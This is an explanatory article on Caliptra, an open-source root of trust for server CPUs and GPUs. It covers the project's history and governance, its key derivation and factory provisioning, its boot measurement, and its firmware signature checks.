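# Caliptra: an open-source root of trust for data-center CPUs and GPUs

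## What Caliptra is and why it was made

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-center chips. It is a small hardware block, with its own firmware, that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip such as a server CPU or a GPU. The block gives the chip a cryptographic identity, records the firmware the chip starts, and signs that record so that someone elsewhere on the network can check it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced the project in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group where data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium under the Linux Foundation, now hosts the code. The name is Spanish for the tip of a root.

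A modern server chip is a *system on a chip* (SoC), a single component that holds processor cores, memory controllers, network links and often several small controllers that the customer never sees. These run firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip before any operating system loads. Firmware is a good place for an attacker to hide because it runs first and remains when all the software above it is reinstalled. Software that loads later cannot reliably check the firmware, because corrupted firmware can give it false answers. Checking therefore has to start in a part that the rest of the system trusts but cannot check, called the *root of trust*.

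A cloud company buys CPUs, GPUs, network cards and drives from many suppliers, and the roots of trust inside them differ. Some are proprietary and others follow only parts of the industry's standards, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the project's main specification. The company cannot read the closed designs or easily compare what they report. At Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, the project's speakers showed a diagram of a system whose parts carried "RoT A", "RoT B" or no root of trust, and Microsoft's checking service had to handle them all. The speakers called this variety a massive drain on operations but gave no figure.

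When the Open Compute Project announced Caliptra, it noted that operators had been making up for the differences with a second root of trust on the motherboard, outside the SoC. But someone with access to the board can place a small device, called an interposer, on the wires between the two chips and alter the data they exchange. CHIPS Alliance says an attacker of "reasonable skill" could do this, and considers a root of trust inside the SoC much harder to defeat.

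### Hashes, signatures and two kinds of boot

Caliptra relies on fuses and hashes, among other standard tools. A *fuse* is a bit in the chip that the factory can burn once and nobody can set back, so chipmakers use fuses for secrets, version counters and anything else that must not change. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. Caliptra's main hash function, SHA-384, turns an input of any length into 384 bits, and changing one character of the input gives an entirely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same SHA-384 hash.

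A *digital signature* needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs some data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed exactly that data. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given company, device or program. Certificates form chains, in which a chipmaker signs a certificate for a chip's key, and the chip uses that key to sign a certificate for a key that its firmware uses.

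A chip can use these tools to start its firmware in two ways, and many chips combine them. In *secure boot*, each stage of code checks the signature on the next stage and runs it only if the signature is valid. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one, stores the hash, called a *measurement*, in a protected register, and then runs the next stage whatever code it contains.

Secure boot keeps unsigned code out, but it gives an outsider no evidence that the check took place. An old release with a known vulnerability also still has a valid signature, so the chip needs a separate version counter to reject it. Measured boot leaves a record that someone else can act on, but it doesn't block any code. Caliptra applies secure boot to its own firmware and provides the measured-boot record for the rest of the chip. From version 1.2, it can also check other firmware against a signed list when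 the chipmaker's own code triggers the check. Version 2.0 added an optional, larger set of blocks with which Caliptra authorizes the rest of the chip's firmware as the chip starts.

The record sits in *platform configuration registers*, or PCRs, an idea that Caliptra shares with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security processor found in most PCs. Firmware cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register:

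new PCR = SHA-384(old PCR || measurement)

The two bars mean that one string of bits follows the other. The old value and the measurement are each 48 bytes long, so the function takes 96 bytes and returns 48.

Suppose that a register starts at zero and that the chip loads program A, which then loads program B. Write *a* and *b* for their hashes. The two steps are:

1. P1 = SHA-384(0 || *a*)
2. P2 = SHA-384(P1 || *b*)

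The final value, P2, depends on both programs and the order in which they load. If A is malicious, it can't hide by removing its hash from P1, because the hash was added before A ran and A has no command to take it out. A can extend the register further, but to hide its presence it would need a value *x* for which SHA-384(P1 || *x*) equals the result of an honest start. No known method finds such an *x* appreciably faster than guessing, and there are 2^384 possible outputs.

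A recipient can learn little from the 48-byte value alone, so the system also keeps an ordinary log that lists *a* and *b*. This log doesn't need protection, because a verifier replays the entries in order and compares the result with the register, and any missing, altered or reordered entry produces a mismatch.

The register is inside the chip, and whoever relays its value to the outside could lie about it. *Attestation* lets a remote party detect such a lie. The remote party sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. Caliptra signs the measurements together with that number, using a private key that only this chip should hold. The remote party then checks the signature, follows the certificates back to a company it trusts, and compares the measurements with a list of versions it accepts. If a check fails, the remote party decides what to do. For example, a cloud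 company might keep the machine out of service, or a customer might withhold the key to its data.

### The announcement of October 2022

The four companies presented Caliptra on 18 October 2022 at OCP's summit in San Jose and shared version 0.5 of the specification for comment. It is a little unclear how much code came with it. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, said version 0.5 of the *RTL* (the source code of a hardware design, from which engineers produce the physical circuit) was available that day, but Microsoft wrote in its post that the code would be released later.

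The public case for Caliptra rested on consistency and transparency. Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and his colleague Bryan Kelly tied both to confidential computing, in which hardware shields a customer's program and data from everyone else on the machine, including the cloud company's staff. A customer who buys that protection wants evidence of it from each chip that touches the data. The Hot Chips speakers pointed out that these customers see the measurements themselves, so differences between suppliers' roots of trust are a problem for them as well as for the operator. Russinovich and Kelly added that more computing now happens in small "edge" sites, where hardware is more exposed to physical attack.

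Another reason, which Google's Partha Ranganathan gave in the announcement, was that many companies could harden one block together. Microsoft (2025) made a similar argument three years later, that one consistent implementation lets a company aim its security spending at one target. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a flaw that the reviewers miss can reach every chip that includes the affected version.

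SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an industry newsletter article that drew on conversations with engineers at the summit, gives a more practical reason for the project. It reports that Microsoft and Google had wanted to implement different forms of root of trust. A company selling chips to both would then have faced two sets of requirements for the same job. This account is compatible with the official reasons and probably better explains why a chip supplier would join.

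Caliptra also makes only part of the SoC transparent. The open part records which code and settings go in, and the chipmaker can keep the rest secret. The speakers at Hot Chips argued that this reduces what has to be proved, because an auditor can examine one small block instead of a whole processor. However, a correct measurement only identifies the firmware that ran and doesn't show whether that firmware was any good.

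The founders kept Caliptra's scope small. According to CHIPS Alliance, which calls it "deliberately minimalistic", this helps competitors agree on the functions sooner, lets more kinds of product use the result, and makes the block easier to publish. Intel was promoting its own on-chip security technology and was not in the group when Shah (2024) reported on the first full version in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*.

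### Who decides

On 13 December 2022 the project joined the CHIPS Alliance, which took on the RTL, the firmware and the test suite (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). OCP kept the specification and still publishes its major revisions, while the CHIPS Alliance hosts the code and the working documents. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may read it, change it and build it into a product without paying.

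Anyone can attend the meetings, and anyone who signs a contributor agreement can submit code. But a technical committee made up of the four founding companies settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of conference slides. If each company has one vote, three must agree to carry a decision. The committee also decides on governance and on who may use the Caliptra name.

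*Caliptra Contributing Process*, by Caleb Whitehead, a hardware engineer at Microsoft, and Tim Trippel, a software engineer at Google, describes how the process for accepting a change depends on its size. A contributor can propose a small fix directly as code. A new hardware component, a different boot process, a new set of commands or anything that affects the security posture first needs a written proposal, which must include the rationale, the alternatives, a test plan and a named maintainer. The committee reviews proposals every two weeks. The contributor may start building while waiting, but the project merges nothing before approval. The consortium's engineers then review the code, run the hardware tests, some of them on proprietary design tools, and sign off any change that is critical to security.

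Anyone outside the project can inspect Caliptra's design and improve it, but four large companies decide what the standard version contains. Two of them buy chips on a very large scale and two sell them, which gives some protection against a design that suits only buyers or only sellers. Small chipmakers and cloud customers have less protection because they have no vote.

### What is inside the block

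Caliptra is in effect a small computer inside the larger chip. Its processor is a VeeR core, an open-source design that uses RISC-V, an instruction set free for anyone to implement. In the 2023 design, this core had 32 KB of *ROM*, memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, along with 128 KB of memory for instructions and 128 KB for data. No other part of the chip can access the instruction or data memory directly.

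The core runs three stages of code. The ROM runs first and checks the other two. The *first mutable code*, or FMC, is the earliest stage that a chipmaker can replace after manufacture. The *runtime* firmware runs last and serves requests for as long as the chip is on. The project writes its firmware in Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents many of the memory errors that cause common security holes.

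Separate cryptographic circuits compute hashes, generate random numbers, make and check signatures, and derive new keys from old ones. The *key vault* stores keys where software cannot read them. Firmware that needs a signature passes the vault a handle, roughly "use key number five", and gets back the signature without seeing the key. The hardware can also restrict a key to one purpose, such as signing. An attacker who takes over the firmware might therefore misuse a key while in control of the chip, but should not be able to copy it and use it elsewhere.

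The 32 PCRs, each 384 bits wide, have similar protection. Hot Chips also lists PCR signing as a hardware function. Firmware can request a signature over the registers, but it cannot choose the key or which registers the signature covers. Caliptra's own boot stages use PCR0 to PCR3. The runtime firmware extends PCR4 to PCR30 on request, and PCR31 collects the measurements that the rest of the chip sends during startup.

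Those requests arrive through a *mailbox*, a piece of memory with a lock. Another controller in the SoC takes the lock, writes a command and its data, and waits for the reply. The controller can use the mailbox to load Caliptra's firmware, deposit a measurement, request a signed report or have a signature checked. The traffic is light, and the core is idle between requests. Caliptra's job is to help start a system or a task, and the specification does not require it to encrypt data at network speed.

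The chipmaker supplies some of the parts around the block, including the memory cells, the fuses and the physical noise source for random numbers. With these included, CHIPS Alliance expects the block to occupy less than 1 mm² of a large SoC. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the version 2.0 specification, gives a lower figure of about 0.25 mm² in modern manufacturing processes, and a start-up time under 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz. A data-center GPU can cover several hundred square millimetres, so area is hardly a reason to leave Caliptra out.

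The specification calls for chipmakers to adopt the code "as-is, without modification", though the licence does not oblige them to. The request follows from the project's purpose. If every supplier changed the block to suit itself, the cloud company would again have to compare many different roots of trust, even though all of them derived from published code. The founders' control of the Caliptra name gives the request some force.

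### Versions and dates

Caliptra's specification has its own revisions, and the project numbers the RTL, ROM, FMC and runtime firmware separately, as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* explains. Their version numbers need not match. Version 1.2, for example, has no RTL of its own, and its firmware runs on 1.0 or 1.1 hardware. The separate numbering matters because a chip's RTL and ROM are fixed once it is manufactured, while its FMC and runtime firmware can still change.

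The dates in the table come from different kinds of records. OCP's revision history covers the specification. The roadmap in the 2025 slides gives a month for each version without distinguishing the specification from the code, which is probably why its dates differ from OCP's by one to three months. Hot Chips also dates a release of the RTL and ROM to August 2023, between versions 0.5 and 1.0, but gives no version number. For version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL specifically.

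| Version | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Specification: October 2022. RTL: announced the same day | First draft, for comment |
| 1.0 | Specification: March 2024. Roadmap: February 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | Roadmap: September 2024 | Faster signature checks in hardware |
| 1.2 | Listed without a date; ROM and firmware only | Checks of other firmware against a signed list |
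| 2.0 | Specification: July 2025. Roadmap: April 2025 | Optional control over the whole chip's firmware; signatures meant to resist quantum computers |
| 2.1 | RTL: announced 15 October 2025. Roadmap: September 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange; key management for storage drives |

In May 2026, version 2.1 was still the newest on the project's release list. Version 2.2 is in development, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) scheduled talks on it for OCP's October 2026 summit, covering broader hardware testing and the option of loading a chip's firmware over USB.

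## How a chip gets its identity, from the factory to its first owner

Chips of the same model come off the production line with identical circuits and ROM, and nothing in Caliptra distinguishes them until the factory gives each one its own random number, called the *unique device secret* (UDS). Caliptra derives all its identity keys from the UDS. Other machines never receive the UDS itself, only a public key derived from it and a certificate, usually from the chipmaker, stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

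Caliptra derives its keys with DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. DICE relies on *HMAC*, a hash that takes a secret key as well as data. Nobody can compute the result without the key, and the result doesn't reveal the key. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* explains that a device can use its UDS as the key and a description of the next code as the data. The output is a new secret for that code, which can repeat the step for the code it starts next. Two devices running the same code get different secrets because each has its own UDS, and a single device gets different secrets for different code.

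### The scrambled seed

The fuses that hold the UDS are in the chipmaker's part of the chip. In a 1.x design, the chipmaker's circuits or boot ROM copy the fuse values into Caliptra's registers at each start, so the chip's most sensitive number passes through hardware that Caliptra doesn't control. The fuses therefore hold it only in scrambled form, as the *UDS seed*. A circuit inside Caliptra unscrambles the seed with an *obfuscation key* that exists only in Caliptra's hardware.

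The chipmaker can build the same obfuscation key into every chip of a design, as presented at Hot Chips. CHIPS Alliance prefers a key unique to each chip, which comes from a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between pieces of silicon. A shared key is weaker because an attacker can buy one chip, take it apart and read the key from its circuits without alarming anyone. CHIPS Alliance expects any secret built into the design to become worthless within "a number of quarters". The attacker would still need the fuse values of each chip they wanted to impersonate, so the specification also calls for shielding around the fuses that forces anyone reading them to destroy the chip.

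Caliptra unscrambles the seed only at a *cold boot*, a start from power-off. The ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance gives the order:

1. The hardware unscrambles the seed and puts the UDS into slot 0 of the key vault.
2. The hardware erases the obfuscation key and the fuse values from its registers.
3. The ROM computes a first secret from the UDS and clears slot 0.

From then until the next cold boot, the chip holds the UDS only as the scrambled seed in the fuses. Firmware that loads later cannot use the UDS, even if the firmware is malicious and fully controls Caliptra's processor.

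The seed is 512 bits long in Caliptra 2.x, although the main specification gives 384 bits in a list of ways to generate it. A few lines after that list, the ROM draws 512 bits, and the fuse map also reserves 512. The ROM specifications for versions 2.0 and 2.1 give 512 too, as does the fuse table in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which lists the seed at 64 bytes. The 384 is probably left over from 1.0, since the early design had a 384-bit HMAC circuit and CHIPS Alliance lists the 512-bit one among the hardware changes in 2.0.

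### From a blank chip to a signed certificate

The first secret that the ROM computes from the UDS is the basis of the chip's *IDevID*, or initial device identity. The term comes from an IEEE standard for identities that manufacturers install in their products. The IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, describes an IDevID as a private key that must stay under the control of a trusted part of the device, together with a certificate that anyone may see. Caliptra can make the private key by itself, but the certificate has to come from outside because one signed only by the chip would not prove that the chip is genuine.

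For version 1.0, CHIPS Alliance sets out the factory procedure roughly as follows:

1. The factory burns the seed into the fuses, together with the chip's serial number and other details for its certificates.
2. The chip signals to Caliptra that it is in the manufacturing state, with debugging locked, and holds Caliptra's processor before it starts.
3. The tester, a machine that the factory connects to each chip, sets a bit that asks for a certificate request and then lets the processor go.
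4. The ROM derives the IDevID key pair and places a *certificate signing request* in the mailbox. The request contains the public key and the details for the certificate, and the ROM signs it with the private key.
5. The tester collects the request and clears the bit.
6. The chipmaker's certificate authority signs the certificate, using a key that it keeps in a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys.

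The IDevID private key stays in Caliptra's key vault. The certificate has a nominal expiry date of 31 December 9999, and the chipmaker cannot renew it because the key depends on fuses that nobody can burn again. Caliptra neither stores nor needs the certificate, but the rest of the SoC must be able to produce it on request. To save space, CHIPS Alliance recommends that the chipmaker keep only the signature in fuses and put a template of the certificate in the firmware. Caliptra's runtime firmware can then combine the two into the certificate that the authority signed.

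In 2.x the larger subsystem has a circuit called the *lifecycle controller*, which makes the factory work through these tasks in a fixed order. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, traces its design to OpenTitan, an earlier open-source root of trust. A new chip starts in the Raw state, in which it is useless. The tester moves it to a test state, checks the silicon, and burns in the password-like tokens that later transitions require. It then moves the chip to the manufacturing state, where the chip receives its seed, the hashes of the keys that will check its firmware, and its certificate. The chip finally enters the production state, in which it ships. The controller records each step in fuses, so a chip can't go back to an earlier state. It can go from any state to Scrap, where the controller destroys the secrets by burning their fuses to all ones.

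The chipmaker doesn't always sign the certificate. Trippel and colleagues describe three business arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who signs the IDevID certificate | What the chip ships with |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes chips for its own use | The company, at the factory or later | The company manages this itself |
| A chipmaker builds for one customer | The customer, when the chip arrives | A UDS but no signed certificate |
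| A chipmaker sells on the open market | The chipmaker | Everything except the owner's own entropy |

When a chipmaker builds for one customer, it collects the certificate requests at the factory and sends them to the customer over a secure channel. A large cloud company can then act as the certificate authority for its own fleet. For chips sold on the open market, the chipmaker is the certificate authority, and everyone who later checks a chip depends on the chipmaker.

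### False requests and the reply in 2.x

The signature on a certificate request proves that the sender holds the matching private key, but not that the key is inside a Caliptra block. Suppose someone on the production line controls the link between the tester and the certificate authority. They generate a key pair on a laptop, fill in a request with plausible details, sign it and send it with the real ones. The authority finds a valid signature and issues a certificate. The attacker now holds a private key that the chipmaker has certified as belonging to a genuine chip, and can use it to sign any measurements on a machine without such a chip.

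CHIPS Alliance acknowledges this attack in the 1.0 specification and says Caliptra 1.0 alone does not fully prevent it. It leaves the defence to chipmakers and tells them to examine every component that handles seeds or requests. It asks, for example, whether the equipment that injects the seeds could burn the same one into several chips. If those chips share an obfuscation key, they will unscramble the seed to the same UDS and have the same identity. With a PUF, each chip would unscramble the seed differently, which is another reason to prefer one.

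Version 2.0 changed two things. First, the ROM now attaches an authentication code to the request. According to the ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance, this is a 64-byte HMAC over the whole package, computed with a secret the chipmaker placed in the chip. The HSM holds the same secret, checks the code and signs only if it is correct. The person with the laptop can still write a request but can't produce the code without the secret.

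The second change lets Caliptra make its own seed. In subsystem mode, the ROM can draw 512 random bits from Caliptra's internal generator and write them to the fuse controller, 32 or 64 bits at a time. It then has the controller compute a digest of that group of fuses, which locks them against further writing. No outside equipment has to supply the seed or have access to it. The ROM doesn't need to scramble the bits before writing them, because the hardware unscrambles whatever is in the fuses, and unscrambling random bits gives other random bits. The result is the actual UDS, which first appears inside Caliptra at the next cold boot.

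Both changes narrow the attack considerably, but they depend on the chipmaker's choices. CHIPS Alliance still allows an outside HSM to supply the seed, as in 1.0, or the factory to combine an outside value with Caliptra's own, and a 2.x chip in passive mode follows the 1.x procedure for seeds. The authentication code protects requests only if its key stays secret. If every chip of a design contains the same key, an attacker who extracts it from one chip can forge requests again. The HSM also has to perform the check, which CHIPS Alliance describes in a guide that chipmakers can ignore without losing the right to use the Caliptra name.

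### How each key comes from the one before

The factory does its work once, but Caliptra derives its keys again at every cold boot. It doesn't need to store them, because the same inputs always give the same keys. The chain has four key pairs. The first two are the IDevID and the *LDevID*, or local device identity. The third belongs to the FMC and the fourth to the runtime firmware, and the specification calls the last two *alias keys*.

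Behind each key pair is a secret, which DICE calls a compound device identifier. Leaving out some fixed labels, the ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance and the main specification from CHIPS Alliance define the secrets like this, with the HMAC key written first:

- IDevID secret = HMAC(UDS, fixed label)
- LDevID secret = HMAC(IDevID secret, field entropy)
- FMC secret = HMAC(LDevID secret, PCR0)
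- runtime secret = HMAC(FMC secret, runtime measurement)

*Field entropy* is a random value that the owner can burn into the chip. PCR0 is the register where the ROM has just recorded the chip's security settings and the hash of the FMC. The code then derives a signing key pair from each secret. In 2.x it derives two pairs from each, one of them for signatures meant to resist quantum computers.

Each key pair needs a certificate, and apart from the IDevID's, Caliptra writes and signs the certificates itself:

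| Key | What the derivation adds | Who signs the certificate | What the certificate states |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The UDS | The certificate authority, usually the chipmaker's | This public key belongs to the chip with this serial number |
| LDevID | Field entropy | The ROM, with the IDevID key | The same, for the LDevID key |
| FMC alias | Security settings, hashes of the chipmaker's and owner's keys, hash of the FMC | The ROM, with the LDevID key | These settings and hashes, and the firmware's version number |
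| Runtime alias | Measurement of the runtime firmware | The FMC, with its alias key | The hash and version number of the runtime firmware |

The settings in the FMC certificate include whether debugging is enabled and whether the chip is still in its manufacturing state. A verifier needs to know this because someone with debug access could watch or alter what the firmware does. The certificate also includes the hash of the owner's key, which lets a verifier check that the right owner controls the chip. The two alias certificates take their validity dates from the firmware package. If the chipmaker and the owner have both set dates, the owner's dates apply.

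The ROM clears the IDevID private key after signing the LDevID certificate, and the LDevID private key after signing the FMC certificate. It also overwrites the secrets those keys were derived from, because it writes each new secret into the same vault slot as the last. By the time the FMC starts, the chip no longer holds any key that could sign a different certificate for the FMC. The FMC in turn withholds its own secret and alias key from the runtime firmware.

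This order limits the damage that bad code can do. The FMC signs the runtime firmware's certificate, so a malicious FMC could put a false firmware hash in it. But the ROM measured the FMC before running it and signed the result with a key that is now gone. A verifier reading the chain from the top therefore reaches the malicious FMC's hash first, finds that it isn't on the list of accepted versions, and has no reason to believe anything further down. The runtime firmware extends the chain to other parts of the SoC the same way, by issuing certificates under its own alias key.

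### What one changed byte does

Caliptra checks the signatures on a chip's firmware before running it. If one byte of the FMC changed after the chip had run the same firmware for a year, the new byte would in practice have come from a signed update or from an attacker who had bypassed the check.

At the next cold boot the ROM clears PCR0 to zero and extends it four times. Write *s* for the security settings, *v* for the hash of the chipmaker's key, *o* for the hash of the owner's key, and *f* for the hash of the FMC:

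1. P1 = SHA-384(0 || *s*)
2. P2 = SHA-384(P1 || *v*)
3. P3 = SHA-384(P2 || *o*)
4. P4 = SHA-384(P3 || *f*)

The changed byte gives the FMC a different hash, *f′*. The first three values stay the same, but the fourth becomes P4′ = SHA-384(P3 || *f′*). The FMC secret was HMAC(LDevID secret, P4) and is now HMAC(LDevID secret, P4′), so the FMC gets a new alias key. The runtime firmware hasn't changed, but it also gets a new alias key, because its secret comes from an HMAC keyed with the FMC secret.

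The IDevID and LDevID do not change, because the ROM derived them only from the UDS, the field entropy and fixed labels, before it had any firmware to measure. A verifier therefore sees a certificate for an unfamiliar FMC key, containing *f′* and signed by the LDevID key it recognizes. It can conclude that a chip it knows has started an FMC it may not know. The new certificates also include the chip's serial number from the fuses, as the old ones did. The certificates' own serial numbers are new because Caliptra computes them from the public keys.

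The altered FMC also can't sign with the original FMC's alias key. That would require the old FMC secret, and the chip no longer holds the LDevID secret from which the ROM could have computed it. If the owner restores the original FMC without changing the settings, the chip derives the old keys again at the next cold boot.

Other changes affect more or fewer keys, depending on where they enter the chain. A new version of the runtime firmware changes only the runtime alias key. A new owner key changes both alias keys, because that key's hash goes into PCR0. Opening the chip for debugging changes all four keys, because CHIPS Alliance then requires the hardware to clear the key vault and replace the UDS with a publicly known debug value. None of the new keys matches the certificate that the chip received in the factory.

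### Field entropy

The chip's first owner can't know what happened to it on the way from the factory. CHIPS Alliance says an attacker in the supply chain has "essentially unlimited time" to *glitch* a chip, which means disturbing its power or clock at the right moment so that it reveals a secret. Anyone who gets the UDS this way without leaving a trace can compute the IDevID key and impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. The chipmaker can't fix this because the IDevID isn't renewable.

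Field entropy lets the owner limit the damage. Caliptra has two 16-byte slots for it, made of fuses that are blank on a new chip. The owner sends a value to the SoC, which should mix it with random bits from its own generator and burn the result into the first free slot. Like the UDS seed, the fuse value goes through the unscrambling circuit at a cold boot. The new value changes the LDevID secret, so after the next reset the chip has a new LDevID and new alias keys below it. CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to do this in a "clean room environment". It also requires the SoC to check that the requester has permission, since an intruder could otherwise use up the slots.

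CHIPS Alliance's reference fuse map for version 2.1.1 instead divides the 32 bytes into four 8-byte items, so it is unclear whether the owner of such a chip can renew its LDevID twice or four times. A single 8-byte item provides 64 bits of randomness, and the threat model in the main specification assumes that cryptography weaker than 128 bits gives no protection, so an owner would be wise to burn two items at a time.

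An attacker who copied the UDS while the chip was in a warehouse can compute the LDevID that the chip had with blank slots. They can't compute the new LDevID, because it depends on a number that didn't exist when they made the copy. But they also hold the IDevID key, so they can sign a certificate for an LDevID they made up. Anyone who only follows the certificates up to the chipmaker can't tell this false chain from the real one.

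The owner therefore has to record the new LDevID. CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to register it when the chip arrives and to check all the chip's later keys against that record. After that, the owner should not accept a different LDevID based only on the IDevID's signature, unless the chip goes through the arrival procedure again. That procedure can't rely on the IDevID alone either, because an attacker may be trying to register a false LDevID over the network at the same time. To guard against this, the owner could read the new public key from the machine over a direct cable.

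This protection only helps those who have the owner's record. A cloud customer who checks a machine's certificates against the chipmaker's authority gains nothing from field entropy unless the owner also vouches for the LDevID in a way the customer can verify. The owner can sign a certificate for the LDevID with its own authority, but Caliptra doesn't produce a request for that certificate, so each owner has to build its own process.

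Field entropy also doesn't protect against an attacker who reads the fuses after the owner has burned the slots. This could happen when a chip is returned for repair, since it goes back into the supply chain with both its UDS seed and its field entropy in place. Anyone who extracts and unscrambles the two values can compute the current LDevID and everything below it. The owner can't rely on the chipmaker to revoke the LDevID certificate, because there is no general revocation service for these certificates. CHIPS Alliance advises owners either to keep a list of accepted LDevIDs, from which they can remove individual chips, or to revoke an authority further up the chain, which can also invalidate many uncompromised chips.

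Owners don't have to use field entropy. If the slots are blank, Caliptra mixes the blank value into the LDevID, which is then as strong as the IDevID. If the first owner has filled both slots, a second-hand buyer can't give the chip a new LDevID, although the chip's identity still works.

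## Starting a chip with Caliptra 1.x

In a 1.x chip, the chipmaker's boot code, not Caliptra, starts the other processors. This code begins with a boot ROM that the chipmaker writes and may keep secret. Caliptra starts alongside this code, collects measurements from it and signs them later on request. The project now calls this arrangement *passive mode*.

Suppose an operator switches on a server whose GPU contains Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance sets out the cold boot roughly as follows:

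1. The chipmaker's reset circuits start the chip's boot ROM and Caliptra.
2. Caliptra's hardware reads the wires that give the chip's security state, clears its secrets if the chip is in debug mode, and signals that it is ready for the fuse values.
3. The chipmaker's boot code or circuits copy the fuse values into Caliptra's registers and set a "done" bit. This locks the values until the next power cycle.
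4. Caliptra's ROM tests its cryptographic functions against known answers, derives the chip's identity keys, opens the mailbox and signals that it is ready for firmware.
5. The chipmaker's boot ROM, which has been waiting for this signal, fetches the first piece of firmware. If this is the chipmaker's own code, the boot ROM hashes it, sends the hash to Caliptra and then runs the code.
6. The chipmaker's code puts Caliptra's firmware into the mailbox.
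7. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware, measures it and starts the FMC. The FMC records the measurement of the runtime firmware and starts it.
8. The chipmaker's firmware loads the rest of the chip's code. Each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it.
9. A remote party sends a random number. The chipmaker's firmware passes it to Caliptra, which returns the first signed report.

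Caliptra has a hashing circuit that the rest of the chip can use, so the boot ROM doesn't need its own hash function. The boot ROM locks the circuit, feeds in the firmware and reads out the hash. It still controls which bytes are hashed.

The chipmaker can load Caliptra's firmware before anything else. In that case, Caliptra's runtime firmware receives all later measurements. Some chips may need to run other code first, for example to reach the storage that holds the firmware. Caliptra's ROM then has to keep the measurements of that code until the runtime firmware can take over.

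### The stash and its limit

The boot code sends these early measurements to Caliptra with the "stash measurement" command. The command contains the measurement (a 48-byte hash), a four-byte label for the component, the component's security version number, and a field for related data, such as the hash of the key that authenticated that number. The ROM extends PCR31 with the measurement and adds an entry to a log in Caliptra's memory. The runtime firmware later reads the log and imports its entries.

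The ROM accepts at most eight measurements. The limit probably comes from the space Caliptra sets aside for individual entries, since PCR31 can be extended any number of times without getting longer. The limit applies only until Caliptra's firmware loads, so a chipmaker with many small controllers can avoid it by loading that firmware early.

CHIPS Alliance requires the chipmaker to record all security-sensitive code and configuration that the chip loads before Caliptra's firmware. If there are more than eight items, attestation must stay off until the next cold reset. Otherwise Caliptra could sign a report that listed only eight items, and a verifier could not tell that any were missing.

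A ninth stash command causes a fatal error in the ROM, and a fatal error clears the key vault. The chip then has no identity keys to sign with until the ROM derives new ones at a cold boot.

The runtime firmware also has a command that turns attestation off. It replaces the runtime secret with zeros and derives a new signing key from them. Caliptra can still produce signatures, but a verifier will reject them because the new key doesn't match the certificate that the FMC issued. This lets engineers diagnose a faulty chip by allowing it to continue starting without being able to pass attestation.

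### How Caliptra checks its own firmware

Caliptra's firmware comes as a package that contains the FMC, the runtime firmware and a *manifest* describing them. The manifest includes the public keys, the signatures, a short header and a table of contents. The signatures cover only the header, but the header contains a hash of the table, and the table contains a hash of each image, so changing one byte of either image causes a mismatch. The ROM therefore doesn't have to repeat the signature check for each image, which saves time because a check takes Caliptra's hardware about 3 milliseconds at 400 MHz.

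The ROM makes these checks in order:

1. It hashes the chipmaker's public keys in the package and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.
2. It does the same with the owner's public keys, if the fuses contain an owner hash.
3. It confirms that the chipmaker has not revoked the key that signed this package.
4. It checks the chipmaker's signature on the header.
5. It checks the owner's signature on the header.
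6. It hashes the table of contents and compares the result with the header.
7. It hashes the FMC, compares the result with the table, and compares the FMC's security version number with a counter in the fuses.
8. It does the same for the runtime firmware, which has its own counter.

The package contains four chipmaker keys for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, and 32 for LMS, a hash-based scheme that should also resist attacks by quantum computers. A fuse determines whether the ROM requires both kinds of signature or only ECDSA. The keys total 1,920 bytes, but the fuses only need to store their 48-byte hash.

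The factory burns this hash once, which fixes all the chipmaker's signing keys for the life of the chip. If someone steals one of the four ECDSA keys, the chipmaker can revoke it by having a fuse bit burned, and sign later releases with another. It can't add a fifth key, because the hash would no longer match. Each LMS key can sign only 32,768 times with Caliptra's settings, but this is far more than a chipmaker is likely to need for firmware releases.

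If any check fails at a cold boot, the ROM reports a fatal error and doesn't start the firmware. Caliptra 1.x can't fetch a good copy itself. The chipmaker's code can reset the chip and try again, perhaps with a spare copy, or continue without Caliptra until the next boot.

### Why there are two signatures

The chipmaker's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner has approved it for its machines. A cloud company may want to test a release before it reaches thousands of servers, and the chipmaker's signature doesn't show whether the company has done so. The owner's signature also protects the owner if someone steals the chipmaker's key. The thief can sign malicious firmware, but a chip that enforces the owner's key won't start it without the owner's signature.

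The owner can't replace the chipmaker's code with its own, because a finished chip always requires the chipmaker's signature. The owner does control the small part of the header that contains the validity dates for Caliptra's certificates. The owner's signature covers this part, but the chipmaker's stops just before it, so the owner can set the dates without asking the chipmaker to sign again.

Caliptra enforces the owner's key if the fuses contain a hash of it and the SoC passes that hash to Caliptra. The ROM then rejects any package without a signature from that key. If the owner fuses are blank, the ROM takes the owner's key from the package. It records the key's hash in PCR0 and in the FMC's certificate, but has no fused hash to compare it with.

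If the fuses are blank, someone who can write to the chip's storage could take a genuine release, replace the owner's key and signature with their own, and have Caliptra start it. The code would still be the chipmaker's, but it might be a release that the owner had rejected. A verifier could notice the unfamiliar owner key and refuse the machine.

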